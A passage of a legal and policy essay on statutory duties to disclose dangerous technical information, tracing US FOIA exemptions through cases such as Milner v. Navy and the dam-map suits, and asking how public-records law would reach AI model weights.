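# Legal Duties to Disclose Dangerous Technical Information, and How They Would Apply to AI Model Weights

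## Duties to disclose and the hazards of technical information

A duty to disclose is an obligation, under a statute, a court order, a contract or the terms of a grant, to give information to the public, an opponent, a partner or a regulator. Most such duties concern ordinary material such as accounts, emails and test results. A few cover dual-use technical information, meaning knowledge, data or code with legitimate uses that could also help someone cause serious harm. Nuclear designs, research on dangerous viruses and encryption software have all raised this problem. The newest case is the weights of an AI model, the numbers it learned in training, because whoever holds them can run and alter the model. The law here is a patchwork, mostly American, and legislators and judges made most of it without AI in mind.

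### The Iraqi document archive

On 16 March 2006 the office of John Negroponte, then the US Director of National Intelligence, began posting on a public website documents that American forces had captured in Iraq. In April the head of the UN inspection commission for Iraq raised concerns about a file on chemical weapons. A commission spokesman told Kerr (*Problems With Iraq, Weapons Persist*) that it contained "recipes", and the Americans took it down about a week later. On 2 November Negroponte's office closed the whole site, after The New York Times asked about papers on Iraq's nuclear work before the 1991 Gulf War. According to VOA's summary of the Times story, arms control officials believed the papers revealed more about building a bomb than the internet and other public sources did.

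No law had required the release. On 2 March, Pete Hoekstra, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, had introduced a bill that would have required the release of more than 48,000 boxes of documents, according to his press release, *Hoekstra Introduces Bill to Speed Iraqi Document Release* (2006). The bill went to committee the same day, and ProPublica's *H.R.4869* lists no later action. Senator Rick Santorum introduced a matching bill two days before the website opened. The day after it opened, Secrecy News (2006), a newsletter on government secrecy, attributed the release to pressure from Hoekstra, Santorum, The Weekly Standard and the editorial board of The Wall Street Journal. President Bush had also pushed for it, telling his national security adviser at a February meeting to "put this stuff out," according to Stephen Hayes's Weekly Standard article *Who'll Let the Docs Out?*, on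 the Washington Examiner's site. Such an instruction comes close to an order for an official who serves the president, but it does not create a legal duty to the public.

U.S. Congress' *H. R. 4869* (2006) would have set up a more orderly process, though perhaps not a safer one. It gave the director until 30 September 2006 to publish or account for every document captured in the recent wars. He could withhold a document if he told the congressional committees his criteria, described the document and explained the decision. Publishing required no such paperwork. Officials on the translation project told Hayes that they had fully translated and analysed only about 3 percent of some two million documents, so such a deadline would have favoured putting unread papers online.

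Sources disagree about how well the posted papers were screened. Brill, in *Reintroducing the Saddam Hussein Regime Collection of the Conflict Records Research Center*, calls them unscreened and unredacted. Negroponte's spokesman said that "strict criteria" had governed the postings. Fox News reported that Andrew Card, a former White House chief of staff, recalled Negroponte warning at the outset that "we don't know what's in these documents". These accounts would be consistent if the reviewers had criteria but lacked the Arabic or the weapons expertise to apply them, though this is a guess.

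The harm is also disputed. Steven Aftergood, who writes Secrecy News, objected in the Federation of American Scientists' *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site* that the basics of bomb construction had been public for decades, and that people had repeatedly raised the same alarm about publications since 1946. He expected the scare to produce more secrecy. He and the Times's experts disagreed about how much a reader could learn from the site that was not available elsewhere. Writers on AI now call the added danger from such information marginal risk. In 2024 the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, based its analysis of openly released models on marginal risk, but cautioned that having one unsafe model already in circulation does not make it wise to release another.

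### Hazard and the other reasons for secrecy

The usual terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Specific data, such as a blueprint or a pathogen's genetic sequence, create a data hazard. A general idea can be dangerous even without the details. Drawing attention to a potent possibility creates an attention hazard, which can raise the risk even when the facts are already public. Under these definitions, the Iraqi nuclear papers were a data hazard, and the news story that led to the site's closure created an attention hazard.

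Bostrom's catalogue also includes lost intellectual property, embarrassment and spoiled football results, so it is too broad for legal purposes. Official definitions tend to be narrower. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, describes dual-use items in export law as items, including software and technology, that have both civil and military uses. The US policy quoted in ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* covers only life sciences research whose products or knowledge someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat.

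Hazard-based withholding means keeping information back because others could use it to cause harm. It protects strangers whom a third person might injure. By contrast, trade secrecy protects the owner against competitors, privacy protects the people a record describes, and officials who withhold information for fear of embarrassment protect themselves or their friends.

In practice, officials can have mixed motives for withholding information. Hayes reported that Negroponte first argued in private that the Iraqi papers were only of historical interest. Negroponte then told Fox News that they included "sensitive and potentially harmful information". Hoekstra suspected that officials simply wanted to avoid upsetting anyone, and Hayes wrote that Negroponte and his staff had repeatedly worried about embarrassing allies. So Hoekstra had some grounds for suspicion, but the UN inspectors' complaint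 in April suggests that Negroponte's warning was sound.

AI developers have similarly mixed motives. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so a company that withholds its weights for safety is also protecting an expensive asset. California's 2025 transparency act for developers of the largest models at least requires them to give their reasons when they redact a published safety document. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security as separate grounds for redaction. The developer must describe and justify each redaction, as far as the underlying concern allows, and keep the full version for five years.

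### Where a duty to disclose comes from

| Source of the duty | Who owes it | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| Public-records statute | A government agency | Anyone who asks |
| Reporting statute | A company in a regulated field | A regulator, and sometimes the public |
| Funding terms | A researcher or institution that took the money | The funder, and often the public through journals and data archives |
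| Contract | The party that made the promise | The other party |
| Court order | A litigant, or an outsider who holds evidence | The opponent and the court |

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the main American public-records statute, gives anyone a right to federal agency records unless one of nine exemptions applies. In 2021 the journalist Steve Coll, who was writing a book about Saddam Hussein, sued the Defense Department under FOIA for records from the Iraqi archive after it failed to answer two requests in time. The department at first claimed that the records were exempt, then settled and handed over thousands of pages and many hours of tape.

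California's act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. It also requires critical safety incidents to be reported to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery.

Information given to a regulator or an opposing litigant can later become public. Members of the public may request a regulator's files, and a document that a litigant files in court may enter the public record. California's legislators exempted incident reports from the state's public-records act, but they also allowed officials to share the reports with the federal government. The state exemption does not bind federal agencies, so an agency that received a FOIA request for the reports would have to find a federal ground for refusing it.

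Iraq gave the chemical weapons file to UN inspectors, as Security Council resolutions required after the Gulf War. The inspectors thought the public should not have it, but another government later captured a second copy and put it on the internet in 2006.

### Four questions for any disclosure rule

Four questions bring out most of what matters in a disclosure rule:

1. Who must disclose, and to whom?
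2. Who judges the hazard?
3. Can the holder disclose a part, or disclose to some people only?
4. Who reviews the decision?

The answers for the 2006 website are poor. Nobody had a duty to disclose the papers to the public, and the office that judged the hazard was under pressure from the president and Congress to publish. Partial disclosure was possible, since the chemical file was taken down in April while the rest stayed up. No outside body checked the papers before they were posted. UN inspectors and a newspaper did so afterwards, more by accident than by design. An official of the International Atomic Energy Agency told Kerr that its inspectors had worried about the site among themselves but had not warned Washington before the Times published its story.

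Hoekstra's bill was clearer, though some of its provisions were weak. It required the director to release the documents to the public and let him judge the hazard himself. He could withhold a whole document, but the bill did not provide for redacting part of one. Congressional committees could read what he withheld, but the bill gave them no power to overrule him.

The third question covers who may see the material as well as which pages they may see. Managed access means giving sensitive material only to vetted people, under conditions. Between 2010 and 2015, a research centre at the National Defense University in Washington opened a small part of the Iraqi archive to scholars who had ethics-board approval and had signed a non-disclosure agreement. The Pentagon has since transferred what it could recover of that collection to the Hoover Institution at Stanford. Registered researchers were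 to read it there on a closed computer system, according to Brill in *The Latest Developments in the Odyssey of the Conflict Records Research Center*. Both sets of conditions mainly concerned personal information. Similar arrangements are possible with AI, and the NTIA describes developers giving weights only to vetted researchers or releasing a model in stages. It is far less clear whether anyone can cut the dangerous part out of a weights file, as a censor blacks out a paragraph.

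### What model weights are

A language model turns a user's text into numbers, combines them with its weights through many multiplications and additions, and uses the result to choose the next fragment of text, repeating the process for each fragment. Developers train the model by adjusting the weights over a very large number of examples until the outputs serve their objective. The finished file of weights is a huge table of numbers and contains no sentences or instructions that a person could read.

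Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), so it fits on a two-terabyte drive. But the model uses 104 billion of its weights for each fragment of text (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3* model card), and running it takes far more than a home computer.

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on its own computers, and users send requests and receive answers. The developer can then watch for abuse, block a customer or repair a fault for everyone at once.

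A competent reader of a bomb design learns what to build but must still find the materials and build it. A weights file is more like the finished machine, because its user needs suitable hardware and some widely available software but does not have to understand the numbers in it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues along these lines that weights instruct a machine and not a human, which makes them similar to object code, the form of a program that a computer executes. The comparison is imperfect, since researchers do study weights directly to learn how models work. Much of what a language model produces is also text, so a user who wants a physical weapon must still find materials and build it, while a user who wants working attack software has less left to do.

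The holder of the weights can also change them. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a fairly small amount of further training, called fine-tuning, can undo this. The NTIA notes that fine-tuning a model takes much less skill, money and computing power than building one.

Nobody can recall weights once they are released. Sites that host models can delete their copies, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers this a significant barrier to casual misusers, but determined people will find a copy that somebody saved. The French company Mistral AI released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down. However, the NTIA notes that very large models tend to run in commercial data centres, where a takedown request has some force. Negroponte's office had the same difficulty on a smaller scale in 2006, when it could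 switch off the website but not retrieve whatever visitors had saved since March.

### What disclosure is for

Accountability is the oldest reason for requiring disclosure. Santorum (2006) introduced his bill by arguing, in *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions*, that the Iraqi papers would help Americans understand why their country had gone to war. He expected the papers to vindicate the war, but his argument holds whatever they show. Similarly, outsiders who have an AI model's weights can test whether it behaves as its developer claims. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) list this benefit first in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

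Scientists also need disclosure to replicate each other's work. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) surveyed papers on AI models for satellite imagery and similar data, and found that 39 percent released no weights. About half of those did release code, but anyone who wanted to reuse the work would have to try to train the model again.

Openness helps defenders too. A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines to look for security flaws in its systems without sending confidential data to a supplier. Attackers get the same model, and they may also use it to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Openness also helps competition. When a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, open weights let smaller firms, universities and poorer countries build on work they could never have paid for.

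Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, a company that releases open-weight models, cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that these benefits may outweigh the added risk. But the sentence they cite is about models "not capable enough to be dangerous", a condition their framework leaves out.

Tse and colleagues argue more convincingly that a developer can release a closed model later but cannot undo the release of an open one. That is a good reason to wait when in doubt, but waiting has drawbacks too. When the research centre in Washington shut in 2015, its copies of the Iraqi records became unavailable for most of a decade. By the time the Pentagon released some of them to Coll, the backup tapes had deteriorated, and technicians had to reconstruct what they could.

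## How freedom of information law treats dangerous records

Anyone can make a FOIA request, including a prisoner or a foreign company. The requester must describe the records well enough for officials to find them, but need not give a reason for wanting them. In *National Archives v. Favish* (2004), the Supreme Court pointed out that FOIA does not provide for protective orders, which in litigation limit who may see a document and how they may use it. An agency can run a managed-access scheme alongside FOIA, but whatever it releases to one requester under the act is open to everyone.

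### From request to lawsuit

The agency has 20 working days to answer, with a short extension in unusual circumstances. Many requests take far longer. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, published in September 2026, reports a record 1.7 million requests in the last fiscal year and an average wait of 171 days for a simple request to the Department of Education.

Officials first have to search for the records, and they can miss important ones. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a non-profit group, asked a US agency for records about two dams it manages on the Mexican border. The agency missed a set of flood maps in its first search, and in its first reply it denied any knowledge of an expert report on one dam's structure. After PEER appealed, the agency searched again and found both. Judge Kavanaugh (2014), in *Public Employees for Environmental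 Responsibility v. United States Section*, saw no bad faith, because the agency had promptly told PEER what it had found.

The agency then decides whether any of the nine exemptions covers the records it has found. Barczewski's Congressional Research Service report, *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* (2024), explains that the exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but do not require it to. Other laws may still forbid the release.

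The segregability rule requires an agency to release any non-exempt part of a partly exempt record that it can reasonably separate. Judge Gleeson (2008), in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Department of Defense*, traces this rule to amendments Congress passed in 1974 over President Ford's veto. Agencies had been mixing ordinary papers into investigative files and then withholding the whole file, a practice one senator called the "contamination technique".

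A requester who is refused can appeal within the agency and then sue in a federal district court. The judge decides the matter afresh, and the agency has to prove that the exemption applies. But the requester has to argue about documents he has never seen. To address this, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, required agencies in *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973) to list the withheld documents and match each one, or each part, to an exemption and a reason. If this list, called a Vaughn index, is too vague, the judge can order the agency to revise it. In *International Counsel Bureau et al v. United States Department of Defense* (2010), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the judge had told the department to supplement its index if it wanted to keep its exemption claims. The department searched again and produced an index of 47 photographs, 45 videos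 and five audiotapes. Judges may also read the documents in private, though in practice they often rely on an official's sworn statement.

None of FOIA's nine exemptions covers a record simply because it is dangerous. They cover classified papers, personnel rules, records that another statute keeps secret, business secrets, internal deliberations, personal privacy, law enforcement, bank supervision and geological data about wells. The law that FOIA replaced had let agencies withhold records when the public interest required secrecy or for "good cause". Congress concluded that agencies had used these phrases to hide their mistakes, and replaced them with a closed list. An agency that wants to withhold a hazardous record must therefore rely on an exemption that Congress wrote for some other purpose.

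### The Navy's explosives maps

In 2003 and 2004 Glen Milner, an activist in the Puget Sound area, asked the Navy for safety data about Indian Island, a munitions base in Washington State. The data gave the minimum distances between stores of explosives needed to keep one explosion from setting off the next. The Navy also used the data to map how far hypothetical blasts would reach. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Justices resolve appellate court split over FOIA exemption*, the Navy released about a thousand pages and withheld 81 documents.

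Both sides cited public safety. Milner said people living near the base had good reason to want to know whether an explosion would endanger them. HeraldNet's *High court rules against government in open records case* reported that an explosion at the Navy's Port Chicago depot killed 320 people during the Second World War. The Navy feared the maps would show an attacker where the munitions were.

The Navy relied mainly on Exemption 2, which covers records "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency". At first, courts mostly read this as covering routine staff matters, such as parking rules and sick leave. But in *Crooker v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco & Firearms* (1981), the D.C. Circuit used it to protect a manual that trained agents in surveillance. The court held that Exemption 2 also covered "predominantly internal" material if its release would significantly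 risk helping people get round the law. This became known as "High 2", and the exemption for routine staff matters as "Low 2". Three other appeals courts adopted High 2, and for thirty years it served as something close to a general exemption for dangerous records.

The Supreme Court's *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011) ended this by eight votes to one. Justice Kagan's majority opinion relied on the word "personnel", which ordinarily refers to human resources. She wrote that the maps concern "the physical rules governing explosives, not the workplace rules governing sailors". She also pointed out that in 1986 Congress had added a test about circumventing the law to Exemption 7(E), which covers law enforcement techniques and guidelines. If Exemption 2 had already protected every internal record that posed such a risk, the amendment would have achieved nothing.

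The government also argued that "personnel rules" could mean any rules written for personnel to follow. Kagan replied that agencies do everything through personnel, so this reading would cover nearly all their internal rules. She already had some evidence that agencies overused Exemption 2. Federal departments had cited it more than 72,000 times in 2009, and the Forest Service had repeatedly used it to withhold the location of birds' nests.

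The Navy told the Court that releasing the data would pose a significant risk to the safe storage of its munitions, and Kagan saw "no reason to doubt" this. The Navy still lost, because Congress had not written the exemption it needed. Kagan wrote that if the other exemptions also failed, the government could ask Congress for a new one.

Justice Breyer dissented and would have kept the existing rule, which he considered settled and workable. He listed records that courts had protected under Exemption 2, including blueprints of buildings where the Department of Agriculture stored biological agents, information that would help hackers enter NASA's computers, and prison plans for controlling riots. Where agencies had overreached, as with the birds' nests, courts had ordered disclosure. He doubted that the alternatives would protect such records adequately, because classifying a building plan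 takes time and makes it harder to share with the local fire department, and Congress might have more urgent work than passing a new exemption.

I find Breyer's list persuasive on the need for some protection, but it does little to show that Exemption 2 provided it.

 

Justice Alito joined the majority but wrote separately to point the Navy towards Exemption 7(F), which covers records "compiled for law enforcement purposes" whose release could reasonably be expected to endanger someone's life or physical safety. Alito argued that law enforcement includes preventing crime and keeping places secure, as well as investigating offences. He added that a record can qualify even if officials first made it for another purpose. For example, architects' building plans may fall within Exemption 7 once an agency has assembled them and given them to law enforcement officers for security purposes.

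The case went back to the lower courts, where the Navy's opening brief relied heavily on Alito's opinion, according to Inside Defense. SEJ's *Despite High Court, Navy Keeps WA Town in Dark on Explosion Threat* (2012) reported that the Navy was still withholding the information in February 2012. Milner received documents describing the risks nine years after his first request, according to a Bloomberg story excerpted in NFOIC's *Activist's nine-year navy FOIA fight ends in Supreme Court win*.

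### Where agencies turned after Milner

The Justice Department's *Exemption 2 After the Supreme Court's Ruling in Milner* listed other exemptions for agencies to try, but acknowledged that some sensitive records would probably fit none of them.

Exemption 1 protects properly classified information. An agency can generally classify a record even after someone has requested it. To do so, officials must find that its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The record must also concern a subject listed in the president's executive order, such as weapons of mass destruction, the vulnerabilities of infrastructure, or scientific or technological matters relating to national security. The order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment.

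An agency can sometimes use Exemption 4, which protects confidential commercial information, to withhold hazardous information that came from a company. A nuclear plant's drawings, for example, may stay secret because the plant's owner has a commercial interest in them. The protection depends on that interest rather than on the hazard, and it may fail if the owner has already published the drawings.

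Exemption 7(F) comes closest to an exemption for danger. Two cases about dams show how far it reaches.

### The dam maps

On 19 September 2001, eight days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the environmental group Living Rivers asked the Bureau of Reclamation for maps of the areas that would flood if the Hoover or Glen Canyon dam failed. The maps showed the communities and power plants in the water's path, the flood's estimated travel times and, in most cases, its depth at key places. The bureau refused under Exemption 2 and later, in court, also cited Exemption 7.

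Judge Campbell (2003), in *Living Rivers, Inc. v. US Bureau of Reclamation*, rejected Exemption 2 because the flood maps contained no rules or practices for staff, and Exemption 7(E) because they did not reveal a law enforcement technique. But she accepted Exemption 7(F), because Congress had authorized the bureau to maintain order and protect people on its lands, and the bureau used the maps in its emergency planning. Its security director also swore that terrorists could use the maps to compare targets and to plan further attacks on evacuation routes.

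Living Rivers offered to let the bureau remove the travel times and depths, which might help someone carry out an attack, and asked Judge Campbell to inspect the maps and release the rest. She declined because the director's statement satisfied her that the bureau had considered carefully what to release, although it had released none of the maps. Living Rivers had weakened its case by submitting no evidence. Still, the ruling was a poor test of segregability, because Campbell made it without looking at the maps even though the requester had suggested a specific cut.

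PEER's case over the two border dams reached the D.C. Circuit a decade later. The agency had first relied on Exemption 2, then switched to Exemption 7 after *Milner*. Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, adopted Alito's view that law enforcement includes prevention, and held that agencies without statutory policing powers can also use Exemption 7. He read 7(F) broadly, so that "any individual" means anyone at all and the agency needs only a reasonable expectation of danger. He wrote that an agency that passes the law enforcement test for documents about critical infrastructure will ordinarily be able to satisfy 7(F) as well.

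A Homeland Security alert provided some concrete evidence of danger. It described an alleged plot by drug traffickers to blow up one of the dams, Falcon, and reported that the traffickers had warned some residents to leave. But Kavanaugh said that agencies would not need such evidence in every case. He also upheld the withholding of parts of the emergency plans under Exemption 7(E). The agency had claimed the exemption for internal deliberations for an expert report on possible structural deficiencies at the other dam, Amistad. The court therefore sent that issue back to the lower court to determine whether Mexican officials had helped write the report.

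PEER's *Ruling Vastly Expands Official Secrecy on Infrastructure* objected that the decision would let agencies hide information about dam failures and chemical spills from the public. The objection has force, since people who live below a dam have an obvious use for a map of where the water would go. PEER wanted the records because it believed the dams were badly managed. Neither judge weighed the benefits of disclosure, because 7(F) does not require it. The judges also did not closely examine how much more an attacker could learn from the maps than from the terrain, although the Bureau of Reclamation said its maps contained information the public could not readily find.

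### Who counts as an individual

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) case produced a much narrower reading of 7(F). The ACLU and other groups had asked for records about the treatment of prisoners held abroad. By 2008 the dispute concerned 21 photographs of American soldiers abusing detainees in Iraq and Afghanistan. The government argued that the pictures could provoke attacks on American troops, their allies or civilians in the two countries. This hazard differs from that of a flood map, because the pictures would anger attackers without helping them plan an attack.

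Gleeson, writing for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, assumed that the pictures might provoke violence but ordered their release. He held that 7(F) requires an agency to identify at least one endangered individual "with reasonable specificity". An informant's relatives abroad would qualify, even if the agency did not know their names. But it was not enough for the government to predict that somebody among the populations of two countries would be hurt. Gleeson compared this to road accidents, which are certain to kill somebody today even though no particular person can reasonably be expected to die in one.

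He also relied on FOIA's structure. Exemption 1 already deals with national security and carries the safeguards of the classification system. If 7(F) covered any danger to anyone, an agency could skip those safeguards by calling a record law enforcement material. The exemption's history supported him as well, since it originally protected only law enforcement personnel, and Congress widened it in 1986 mainly to cover people such as witnesses and officers' families.

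Gleeson criticised *Living Rivers* for failing to consider how specifically an agency must identify the people at risk. The two dam cases may still meet his test. Kavanaugh noted that the Second Circuit had itself indicated that people living downstream of a dam would be a specific enough group.

In 2009 Congress passed a statute that allowed the government to withhold such photographs, and the Supreme Court vacated Gleeson's ruling so that the lower court could consider the new law. The litigation continued until 2018, when the Second Circuit held in *American Civil Liberties Union v. United States Department of Defense* that the Secretary of Defense had properly certified the photographs for withholding. Other judges can still adopt Gleeson's reasoning, but they are not bound by it.

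The disagreement matters most for technical knowledge that someone could use anywhere. If a government laboratory held a method for making a virus spread more easily, Kavanaugh's reading would probably cover the danger, but Gleeson's might not, because the possible victims include everyone. The laboratory would also have to show that somebody had compiled the method for a law enforcement purpose, which is difficult for ordinary research. It could try to meet this requirement by giving the file to security officers. Justice Scalia once called this gap "a hole one can drive a truck through" and warned that agencies could abuse such transfers.

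### Secrecy statutes for particular hazards

Exemption 3 avoids these difficulties by covering records that another statute keeps secret. That statute must either forbid disclosure outright or identify what an agency may withhold. If it was passed after the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009, it must also cite Exemption 3. The court asks whether the statute qualifies and whether it covers the record. Congress or the official whom the statute puts in charge has already made much of the judgment about the hazard.

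Congress has written several of these statutes to cover information about hazards. The Justice Department's *Homeland Security Law Contains New Exemption 3 Statute* (2003) describes one from 2002 that protects information about critical infrastructure obtained by the new Department of Homeland Security. Another 2002 law, now 42 U.S.C. 262a(h), covers dangerous pathogens and toxins. Laboratories must register with the federal government before working with those on an official list, and the law bars federal agencies from releasing the registrations under FOIA. It also protects information that would show which laboratory holds which pathogen or toxin, site-specific security measures, and the notices that laboratories file after a theft, loss or accidental release. For inspection reports, however, an agency may withhold the identifying parts only if it determines that disclosure would endanger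 public health or safety.

The main provision for military technology is 10 U.S.C. 130, which lets the Secretary of Defense withhold technical data with a military or space application if exporting it would require a licence. Technical data includes blueprints, instructions and computer software. In *Newport Aeronautical Sales v. Department of the Air Force* (2012), the D.C. Circuit allowed the Air Force to withhold technical manuals on this basis, although qualified contractors could apply for such material through a separate Pentagon directive, a form of managed access outside FOIA. Because the statute depends on export rules, changes to those rules can also change what the department may withhold from the public.

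Congress responded to *Milner* faster than Breyer had feared, at least for the Defense Department. The U.S. Code's *Treatment under Freedom of Information Act of critical infrastructure security information* (2013) records that 10 U.S.C. 130e became law on 31 December 2011, less than ten months after the decision. The statute allows the secretary to exempt from disclosure information about the security of the department's critical infrastructure. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §130e*, this information means unclassified details of vulnerabilities that someone could exploit to cause serious disruption or damage. The examples include explosives safety information, so the statute covers the kind of record Milner had requested.

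Section 130e also requires the secretary to determine in writing that the public interest in disclosure does not outweigh the case for secrecy, which 7(F) does not require. The public can ask to see the reasons. If the two sides are equal, the information stays secret. This is a better design than High 2 because it specifies the hazard and makes an official explain the decision. But it applies only to Defense Department information, so a civilian agency with a similar map needs another exemption to withhold it.

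### The foreseeable-harm test

Under the FOIA Improvement Act of 2016, an agency may withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest that an exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. Before that, the Justice Department had asked agencies to apply a similar test only as a matter of policy, and had warned them against relying on "speculative or abstract fears".

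Under this test, an agency that wants to withhold a record must identify an exemption that covers it and then show foreseeable harm. Harm alone is not enough. Had the test existed in 2011, it would not have helped the Navy, because the Court had already accepted the Navy's prediction of harm.

The foreseeable-harm test has the most effect on records such as internal deliberations, which agencies once withheld almost automatically. In *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. FBI* (2021), the D.C. Circuit required a concrete explanation of how releasing the particular material would do harm. The test adds less for dangerous records, because Exemption 7(F) already requires an expected danger and classification already requires expected damage to national security. The 2016 act also does not apply the test to Exemption 3, so an agency can withhold a pathogen registration without showing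 that releasing it would hurt anyone.

### The infections at Texas A&M

Secrecy about hazardous work can be dangerous, as a case at Texas A&M University showed in 2007. Edward Hammond ran the Sunshine Project, a small group that monitored research on biological weapons agents. He requested records from the university under the Texas public information act. The records showed that a laboratory worker had caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in 2006, and that the university had not reported the infection to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) as federal rules required. The university reported it in April 2007, after Hammond began asking. Further records showed that three other workers had tested positive for exposure to the bacterium that causes Q fever.

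The CDC suspended the university's work with listed pathogens that summer, and its inspectors found more violations. In 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million. The federal oversight system had depended on the laboratory to report its own accidents, and the laboratory's failure to do so came to light only through an outsider's records request.

Hammond could do this because Texas A&M is a state university, subject to the state's records law. A FOIA request to the CDC would have failed because the agency had no report to release, and section 262a(h) would have barred it from disclosing one if the university had filed it. The rule has some basis, because an accident notice can reveal which laboratory holds a dangerous agent. But news that a worker has fallen ill is much more useful to the worker's colleagues and neighbours than to a thief who wants the bacteria. A narrower statute could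 have protected the inventory and security arrangements while allowing the public to learn about accidents.

### The British exemptions

Section 38 of the UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 exempts information if its release would endanger, or would be likely to endanger, anyone's safety or physical or mental health, whether or not the record relates to law enforcement. Section 24 exempts information when the exemption is required to safeguard national security, even if the information has no classification marking. A minister can certify that section 24 applies, but a tribunal can review the certificate.

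Both exemptions are subject to a public-interest test, under which the authority may withhold the information only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs that in disclosure. A tie therefore favours release, which is the reverse of section 130e. A dissatisfied requester can complain for free to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator, and either side can then appeal to a tribunal. In Britain, an exemption would plainly have covered the danger from the maps, but the authority would also have had to weigh the interest of Milner's neighbours in knowing whether they lived within range of an explosion.

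## Whether a public-records request could reach model weights

If someone files a FOIA request for the weights of an AI model that finds software flaws, the outcome depends largely on how the agency obtained the model. The agency may have trained it, paid a university to train it, or borrowed it from a company for testing.

No reported decision appears to deal with a request for model weights. The nearest precedents involve requests for court rulings, diabetes data and a computer program that predicts how carmakers will respond to pollution limits.

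### Agency records

FOIA covers only "agency records". In *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989), a publisher asked the department for copies of court rulings that its tax lawyers had received in their cases. The Supreme Court ruled for the publisher, even though the department had not written the rulings and the courts already made them available. The Court held that the agency must have created or obtained the material and must control it when the request arrives. Control means that the material came into the agency's possession in the legitimate conduct of its official duties.

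Weights that an agency's staff trained on its own computers plainly meet both conditions, and weights that a contractor trained and delivered usually do too.

Weights trained by a federal grantee are usually not agency records, so FOIA does not cover them. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), a group of doctors sought the raw data from a federally funded study of diabetes treatments. The Supreme Court held that the data were not agency records because no agency had used its right to obtain them. A model on a university's servers is therefore out of reach even if federal money paid for all of its training. If the agency obtains a copy, FOIA applies to that copy, so an agency worried about disclosure has a reason not to request one.

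Congress tried to close this gap in 1998 with the Shelby Amendment, a spending-act provision that told the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to make data produced under federal grants to non-profit institutions available through FOIA. OMB's much narrower rule requires an agency to obtain a grantee's data only if the data support published findings that the government used in developing an action with the force of law, such as a regulation. The rule defines research data as recorded factual material that scientists commonly accept as necessary to validate findings, and it excludes trade secrets.

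Weights might fit that definition, since nobody can fully check published claims about a model without them. A university could reply that weights are a product of the research, not a factual record of it. This dispute will seldom matter for a model that finds software flaws, because few regulations rely on such models. It is more likely to matter for a model that predicts whether chemicals are toxic.

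The company's model is the hardest of the three cases. Suppose the company copies its weights onto an agency's computers for a month of testing and requires the agency to delete them afterwards. The agency has obtained the weights in the course of its duties, so under the plain words of *Tax Analysts* they are agency records for that month. But the D.C. Circuit also considers whether the creator meant to keep control, whether the agency can use and dispose of the material freely, how far its staff relied on the material, and whether it became part of the agency's files. A strict loan agreement would help the agency on the first two points, while thorough testing would help the requester on the third. The Supreme Court has been wary of making the answer depend on a creator's intentions, so the agreement might not be decisive.

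Companies can avoid the question by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting officials send queries to the model. The agency then holds the test results, which a requester can ask for, but not the weights.

### Whether a model is a record

Since 1996, FOIA's definition of a record has covered information in any format, including electronic ones, so a weights file seems to qualify. The main authority against this is *Gilmore v. Department of Energy* (1998), in which a federal judge in California refused a request for video-conferencing software from a privately run government laboratory. The judge found that the department did not control the software and that it revealed nothing about how the department worked. An agency could argue that a model is likewise only a tool. That argument is less convincing when the agency trained the model itself, because the model's strengths and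 blind spots show what the agency can detect.

A later appeals court treated a computer program as a record without discussing whether it was one. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had built a program, OMEGA, to forecast which technologies carmakers would adopt to meet a limit on greenhouse gases, and at what cost. It had released five versions over a decade and used to give the current one to anyone who asked. In August 2018 the government proposed to freeze the limits at their 2020 levels. The EPA relied on another agency's model for the proposal, although about four months earlier it had told the Office of Management and Budget that this model consistently overestimated costs. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, requested the unreleased versions of OMEGA in August 2018 and sued when the EPA missed its deadline.

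OMEGA has five parts. Spreadsheets supply the data and assumptions, such as fuel prices and the limit under study, and a set of small programs sorts them. The "core model" then tries combinations of technologies on each carmaker's fleet until it finds the cheapest way to meet the limit. The last two parts are the raw results and the programs that tidy them up. NRDC narrowed its request to everything except the raw results. The EPA released three of those four parts but withheld the core model under Exemption 5, arguing that releasing it would expose the agency's internal deliberations.

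The trial judge agreed with the EPA, but the Second Circuit reversed that decision in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2020). Judge Lynch, writing for the court, found that any subjective views in OMEGA were in the spreadsheets, which the EPA had already released. The core model made the same calculations on every run, and he compared it to "a specialized calculator". The privilege exists to let officials speak candidly to one another, and he did not see how releasing the core model would make them less candid.

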